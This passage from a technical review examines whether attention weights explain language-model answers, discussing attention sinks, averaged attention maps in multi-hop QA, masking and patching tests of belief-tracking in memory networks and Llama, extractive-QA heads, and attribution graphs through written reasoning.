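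Their experiments used simpler classifiers of film reviews and news, not transformers or question-answering models. Efficient attention gave almost the same predictions as the original weights, which the algebra guarantees apart from rounding. Replacing each weight with one minus that weight changed the predictions, which is unsurprising after such a large change. Efficient attention is therefore a valid way to remove irrelevant differences, but these results don't show that it explains a transformer's answers.

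### Attention sinks

Many tokens in a transformer, called attention sinks, receive a lot of attention without supplying relevant content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the first token and strong delimiters as typical sinks in current language models, and the classification and separator markers as typical sinks in older models such as BERT. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful to it. A spare hop in MemN2N has the same problem.

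BERT seems to make this harmless by keeping the sinks' transformed vectors short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, the more attention a separator marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). Brunner and colleagues likewise found that the separator's peak in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention.

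But a sink can affect the output without supplying content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B tends to point away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the others point slightly towards one another (about 0.2). As they shrank the first token's vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. This fits the measurements, but the model was trained with the sink present, so any change to it might make the predictions worse.

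*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that sinks are concentrated in certain heads, many of which seem to contribute little. Yet removing the start-of-text marker can badly damage a model that learned to rely on it.

Deleting the first token's column from an attention map doesn't remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks across 11 model families. They arise mainly in the middle layers, and some last longer than others. In the translation model studied in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), the sinks are language tags and punctuation marks, wherever they occur in the text. That paper recommends keeping only content words before analyzing attention weights.

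This filter could remove useful information, since punctuation sometimes gathers content from the words before it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests a better test, looking for tokens that combine a high weight with a short value vector. It also notes that a built-in sink doesn't fully solve the problem, because the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention.

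If researchers remove attention sinks and rescale the remaining weights, the map no longer shows how much total attention the other tokens received. The rescaled Penn Treebank and Text8 maps have a similar limitation.

### An averaged map from 2026

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, from January 2026, shows how researchers use averaged maps with current models. The researchers gave five language models questions, each with 18 documents, two of which contained the necessary facts. They placed these two documents in the first, middle or last third of the list, or in two different thirds. In some runs, they also told the models which two documents contained the answer.

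On MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, accuracy depended on which third the two documents were in, and hardly at all on the distance between them within that third. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of the questions correctly when both documents were in the first third and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores. The researchers call this the weakest link effect, because the document in the worse position seems to limit the result.

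The effect is weaker in some models. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7% with both documents in the first third, 28.2% with both in the middle, and 30.1% with one in each. The 30.1% is about halfway between the lower of the other two scores and their average.

Naming the right documents raised accuracy on MuSiQue for every model and position, by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were in the last third. The researchers conclude that the models often fail because they overlook a document rather than because they can't combine the facts. They acknowledge that the instruction also makes the task easier by narrowing the search from 18 documents to 2, so the gain is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by overlooking documents. On NeoQA, which has questions about invented news events, the gains were smaller and not always significant. Qwen3-8B was less affected by misleading instructions when it reasoned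 at length before answering, which took about six times as many tokens.

To support this conclusion, they made attention maps for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, using the attention from the first answer token. For layer *l* and document *d*, they averaged the weights over all H heads and all the tokens in the document, then converted the results into shares:

M(l, d) = (1 / (H|d|)) Σₕ Σᵢ a(l, h, i)

share(l, d) = M(l, d) / Σₑ M(l, e)

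Here a(l, h, i) is the weight of token *i* in head *h*, |d| is the number of tokens in the document, and the second sum runs over all 18 documents. The maps show each document's share with the instruction minus its share without it, averaged over 100 examples. The shares of the two named documents rose, mainly in the later layers and fairly evenly across heads.

Comparing two conditions is clearly better than using a single average, because any sink that takes the same share in both cancels out. Using shares also excludes attention to the start of the prompt. But the shares always add up to 1, so the maps can't show whether total attention to the documents rose or fell.

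The choice of examples limits what the maps can show more seriously. The researchers first took every example that the model got wrong without the instruction and right with it, then filled the remaining places with examples it got right both times. They left out examples that it got right only without the instruction, and their rule also excludes those it got wrong both times. The model therefore answered all 100 examples correctly with the instruction.

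A model might attend more to any document that an instruction names, whether or not this helps it answer. If the shares rose just as much in the excluded examples, the rise wouldn't explain why some answers improved. Separate maps for all four groups would show whether the rise was larger when the instruction worked.

The two datasets' maps may also contain quite different shares of corrected answers. With both documents in the first third, the instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.3 points on 1,246 MuSiQue questions, so it corrected about 90 more answers than it made wrong. On 402 NeoQA questions, accuracy rose by 4.0 points, a net gain of about 16 answers. If the placement used for the maps gave similar gains, at least 90 of the 100 MuSiQue examples were corrected answers, but the NeoQA map could contain as few as 16.

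In both maps, the necessary documents are first and second in the list, although the instruction helped this model more on MuSiQue when those documents were in the middle or last third. The maps therefore don't show the positions where overlooking a document seems to matter most. The choice of token may also be a problem, because the MuSiQue prompt asks for an answer in a format that opens with a curly bracket, and the "first answer token" may be the bracket rather than a word of the answer.

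The maps also cannot show that the shift in attention caused the improvement, because the instruction changed the prompt as well as the attention. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change the attention while keeping the prompt the same, as in some of the experiments in the next section.

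## What happens to the answer when the attention or the facts are changed?

Burns and colleagues inferred from averaged attention maps that their memory network answered second-order belief questions by detecting the word "exited", but they never changed the sentence containing that word or the attention to it. Both changes are easy to make in a memory network. Researchers have recently made similar changes in large language models, including some that answer questions about beliefs.

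### How to test the claim about "exited"

In the false-belief story, Sally sees the milk in the fridge and leaves. Anne then moves the milk to the pantry. Suppose the network correctly answers "fridge" to the question "Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?" If the network relies on "Sally exited the kitchen", blocking that sentence should change the answer to "pantry", which is the correct answer when nobody leaves.

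One way to block the sentence is to mask its slot at a single hop. The researcher sets its attention weight, pᵢ, to zero and rescales the other weights so that they add up to 1 again:

p̃ⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pᵢ)

If a sentence is masked at only one hop, the other hops can still read it, so the researcher should mask it at each hop in turn and then at all hops together. In MemN2N, masking a sentence's memory slot at every hop keeps its content from affecting the answer.

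Rescaling can cause trouble when the masked weight is close to 1. Suppose the exit sentence has a weight of 0.998 and two other sentences have 0.0015 and 0.0005. After masking, those two have 0.75 and 0.25, so two sentences that had almost no effect now supply everything the hop adds to the query. The answer may then change because of them, not because "exited" is missing. Leaving the other weights alone avoids this, but the hop then adds almost nothing to the query, which probably never happened in training. Trying both methods is safest.

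Deleting the sentence from the text makes the false-belief story identical to the true-belief story. The correct answer is then "pantry", so even a network that tracks beliefs should change its answer. Deletion can therefore show that the network uses the sentence, but not how the network uses it.

Nematzadeh and colleagues' best network answered the second-order question correctly for only 42.9% of true-belief stories. This suggests that deleting the exit sentence would change "fridge" to "pantry" in at most about 43% of cases, if the stories are otherwise alike. That would be a poor result for the claim, although other stories in the network's memory may also contain "exited".

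Replacing "Sally" with "Mary" in the exit sentence would be more revealing. The word "exited" stays in the same slot, but Sally now sees Anne move the milk. A network that only detects "exited" should still answer "fridge", while one that tracks who exited should answer "pantry".

Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) describes it as a way to measure whether a component is causally necessary. One could run the network on the false-belief story, save the query after the first hop, and put it into a run on the true-belief story, which has no exit sentence for later hops to read. If the answer changes from "pantry" to "fridge", what the first hop retrieved was enough to change it. Path patching, a finer version, changes only what one component passes to another, so it could separate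 the exit sentence's routing effect from its direct effect.

Researchers can remove an attention head from a transformer by setting its output to zero or to its average over many examples. MemN2N has no heads, but they can drop the result of a whole hop. If the answer changes, it depended on that hop, though perhaps for something other than the exit sentence. It helps to ask a control question whose answer doesn't depend on the exit, such as where the milk was at the beginning.

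| Intervention | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the exit sentence at every hop, or delete it | "Fridge" becomes "pantry" | The answer stays "fridge" |
| Change "Sally exited" to "Mary exited" | The answer stays "fridge" | "Fridge" becomes "pantry" |
| Copy the query after hop 1 into the true-belief story | "Pantry" becomes "fridge" | The answer stays "pantry" (this counts only against hop 1) |
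| Drop one hop, or remove one head | The belief answer changes and the control answer doesn't | Neither answer changes |

### Duplicates, compensation and unnatural inputs

Tan and colleagues take a negligible change as a sign that a component is dispensable. This inference fails for duplicates, such as the sentences in which both Sandra and Daniel went to the garden.

Some methods remove facts in random combinations to get around this, but they can miss things too. Suppose a story contains two facts, each removed with probability one half, and the answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A fact's random-removal score is the average answer score when the fact is present minus the average when it is absent.

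| | Loss from removing one fact | Loss from removing both | Random-removal score of each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both facts are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The random-removal score detects duplicate facts, but it gives them the same value as two facts that work only together, like those in the milk story. A researcher also needs to remove each fact on its own to tell these cases apart.

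Compensation is harder to detect, because the backup may do nothing until the intervention. If a researcher masks the exit sentence at hop 1, the query for hop 2 changes, and the weight on that sentence at hop 2 might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer would stay the same even though the network normally depends on hop 1. Checking the later weights would reveal this, and holding them at their old values would prevent it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that the effect of removing one head can depend on whether another is present, so a head may have no fixed importance. They also report that when Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn, most removals made little difference, and the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important.

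Unnatural inputs can produce the opposite error, in which the answer changes but the change is little evidence of how the model uses the sentence. A story in which Mary leaves a kitchen she never entered, for example, is unlike those the network was trained on. Setting a head's output to zero can have a similar effect, so some researchers replace it with the head's average output instead. Masking an irrelevant sentence in the same way gives a baseline for how much masking itself disrupts the model. Predicting a specific new answer is also a better test than counting any change as a success.

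### How Llama tracks who can see what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) provides the best causal evidence on belief questions. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person can't know. Some stories add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." The paper's main model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, answered 95% of the questions correctly without these sentences and 92% with them. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

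In one experiment, the right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the right answer to the contrasting story was "tea", the first. Prakash and colleagues copied the model's state at the prompt's last token from the contrasting run into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the state already contained the drink. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

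This happened because the state in those layers contained the drink's place in the order, not its name. The copied state pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this particular wrong answer so consistently.

On this account, the model looks up the same drink twice from the last token. The first lookup uses the person and the container to find the drink's place in the order, and the second uses that place to fetch the word. An attention map would probably show high weights on "coffee" both times, but not that the two lookups retrieve different information. It might not show any high weight on "Carla", because the model has already copied the information about her to the position of "coffee".

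The experiment closest to the claim about "exited" changes whether one person can see the other. The person in the question can't see the other's actions in the original story, so the answer is "unknown", but can see them in the contrasting story. Prakash and colleagues copied states at the sentences about who can observe whom, at the question and answer tokens, or at both.

| States copied from the contrasting story | Layers at which the answer changed |
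|---|---|
| Visibility sentences only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, changing either place alone had no effect. Prakash and colleagues think that the model has by then stored matching labels in both places, that the attention uses these labels to connect the two places, and that replacing one label breaks the match. A researcher who patched only the visibility sentences at layer 27 would have wrongly concluded that the answer didn't depend on them.

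The labels that mark the order of the characters and containers posed a similar problem. Changing them where they first appear had little effect, because the model's copies of them changed together and still matched. The answer changed only when the researchers held one copy fixed.

These results are good evidence that a language model can connect a sentence about seeing with the right person. A rule that only looks for a word would not easily handle the example above, which contains both "can observe" and "cannot observe". However, the task is easier than the Sally-Anne test because the stories state who can see whom, whereas a reader of the Sally-Anne story has to infer it from Sally's exit. The prompt also explains that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of belief stories,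 but couldn't repeat every experiment with those stories.

Most of these experiments changed the states that determine attention, not the attention weights. In one exception, the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored its access one layer at a time. Blocking access weakened the patching effect, most persistently when they blocked both the first visibility sentence and the story sentence about the person being observed. The researchers speculate that the second visibility sentence normally collects that person's order label.

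### A head that finds the answer even when the model ignores it

In extractive question answering, the model copies its answer from a text. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of three language models that do this. They collected 1,000 factual questions and had another model write a passage for each. In one version of each passage, they replaced the answer with a similar one. For example, one passage placed Antarctica's highest mountain in Africa, so a model that answers "Africa" must be using the passage. In the other version, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to answer from memory.

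They then replaced the states of individual components with those from runs on unrelated passages and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. When the models answered from the passage, replacing the states of about 10 attention heads lowered this probability below 5% on average. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads, with little overlap between the two groups. Disabling the heads used to answer from the passage lowered accuracy on other datasets more than disabling random components did.

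In each model, one head in the passage group concentrated its attention on the answer. Basu and colleagues used this head to identify the source of an answer. This worked better than asking the model for its source or using gradients. For long answers, removing the sentences that the head selected also lowered the probability of the response more than removing sentences chosen by other methods. In these cases, attention did point to text that the model used.

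However, the head still attended strongly to the dash when the model answered from memory. Its map would show attention on the place where the answer should be, even though the model got "Antarctica" from elsewhere. The head seems to find where an answer belongs whether or not the model takes its answer from there.

Basu and colleagues also increased the attention to that place, and the models then took their answer from the passage for 92% of the questions they had answered from memory. Disabling the main components for memory instead had this effect for 68%. These passages contain a dash in place of the answer, so the models presumably repeated the dash when they switched to the passage.

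The researchers multiplied the highest match score in the passage by 10 for every head in three layers. Raising a score from 2 to 20, for example, multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 66 million. The result shows that these heads can override the model's memory when their attention is increased to this extreme, but not that their ordinary attention decides the answer.

The selected head was less accurate on questions that need several steps. Basu and colleagues compared its choices with the correct sources in HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and reported these F1 scores. "Hop" here means a step the question requires, not a reading of a memory.

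| Hops in the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Most of the drop occurs between one and two hops and at five hops. The groups differ in size, especially above two hops, so the small rise at three may mean nothing. The researchers chose the head using simple questions and expect that choosing it on multi-step questions would work better. The scores measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not faithfulness.

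### Shifting attention towards function words

Changing attention across a whole model can have much less effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information from earlier in a text. They added a constant to the match score of every such token, in every layer and head. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a function word's weight by about 7.4 relative to a content word's.

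The intervention did move the attention. The average weight on function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These percentages are relative to small starting weights, not shares of all attention.

The models' behaviour mostly didn't change with their attention. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, with almost no effect overall. LLaMA-3.2-3B worsened by up to 5 points, but the researchers ran it with only two random seeds. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it.

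That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. The models were predicting Wikipedia text, not answering questions, and the researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where they also report no benefit, the attention may not have moved much. More importantly, they pushed every head's attention towards every comma and "the", which favours no particular fact. Basu and colleagues changed selected layers and the place where an answer belonged, and most of the answers changed.

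Dangal and Shakya also ran a test closer to question answering. Each text contained four invented facts about people with rare names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. They compared the results with how far each model's average attention had fallen from its level at five tokens.

| At a distance of 80 tokens | Fall in average attention | Right name ranked first |
|---|---|---|
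| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

OPT's attention fell less than LLaMA's, and OPT found the right name more often. The fall in attention would predict this difference, although they write that it would predict the opposite. But three models that differ in many ways can't settle the question. A better argument for their view is that OPT's success rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80, while its average attention fell. However, the spacing between the facts also changed with the distance, which could have made the task easier.

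### Using attention to predict what a removal will do

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which learns how far to trust each head when predicting the effects of removals, scores each part of the text as

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θ(l, h) a(l, h, s)

where a(l, h, s) is the attention that head *h* of layer *l* gives to part *s* while the model writes its response, and θ(l, h) is the head's learned coefficient. For the removals, they masked random parts of the text in every layer and head, which is the transformer's version of masking a slot at every hop.

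Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. Once trained, the method takes less than half as long as one run of the model, whereas methods that test removals for each example need at least 32 runs for similar results.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the text for HotpotQA questions, which require two passages from a mostly irrelevant set. They kept the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 random removals per question. This is a weaker test of causal use than the removals themselves, because a passage can help with the second answer without having influenced the first.

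Since the method adds up separate scores, it also can't distinguish duplicate facts from facts that only work together. To tell them apart, researchers still have to remove the facts one at a time and in pairs.

Attention patterns can also help find heads worth removing. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, used them to predict whether models would complete Java code correctly, with an accuracy of 55% to 70% depending on the task. Removing some of the heads this analysis identified raised the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. These heads affected the output, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of the code the models relied on.

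*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) examines a small number-theory model. The input with the largest patching effect (0.034) received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head shown, while the input that received the most attention (0.101) had a patching effect below 0.01.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can repeat facts from the passage. Once a model has written "The director is Martha Coolidge", it can take the name from that sentence instead of the passage. Deleting the passage but keeping the sentence might not change the answer, even though the model needed the passage to write the sentence.

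Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence back through these intermediate sentences. Any existing method, such as deletion or a combination of attention and gradients, first scores how much each generated sentence depends on everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, the total influence is

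Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term is direct influence, the second passes through one intermediate sentence, the third through two, and so on.

Suppose the answer depends 0.8 on the sentence naming Coolidge and 0.2 on the question, and that sentence depends 0.6 on a passage about the film and 0.4 on a passage about an actress in the film. Both passages would have direct scores of zero. Multiplying along the graph gives the film passage 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the actress passage 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, with 0.2 left for the question. Attention rollout multiplies in a similar way through layers, but here the steps are sentences a person can read.

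Walker and Ewetz tested the graphs on 500 examples from MorehopQA, whose questions require finding facts and then reasoning about them. They replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked the probability of the original output. The numbers below are the average areas under the probability curves, so a lower number means a method found influential sentences sooner.

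| Method for the direct scores | Llama 3 8B, direct only | Llama 3 8B, with graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct only | Qwen 3 8B, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replacing sentences with text from another model | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Replacing sentences with end markers | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

The graph improved every method on both models, which is good evidence that direct scores miss influence passing through the model's own sentences. The scores that include attention remained the worst of the three even with the graph. The comparison slightly favours the method that replaces sentences with end markers, because the test damages the prompt in the same way. Text from another model makes more natural replacements but did no better in this test.

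Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. It discards negative scores, so it leaves out sentences that made an output less likely. The prompt's influence on each generated sentence also has to add up to 1, so if a model answered from memory without using the passages, the graph would still show the whole answer as coming from the prompt.
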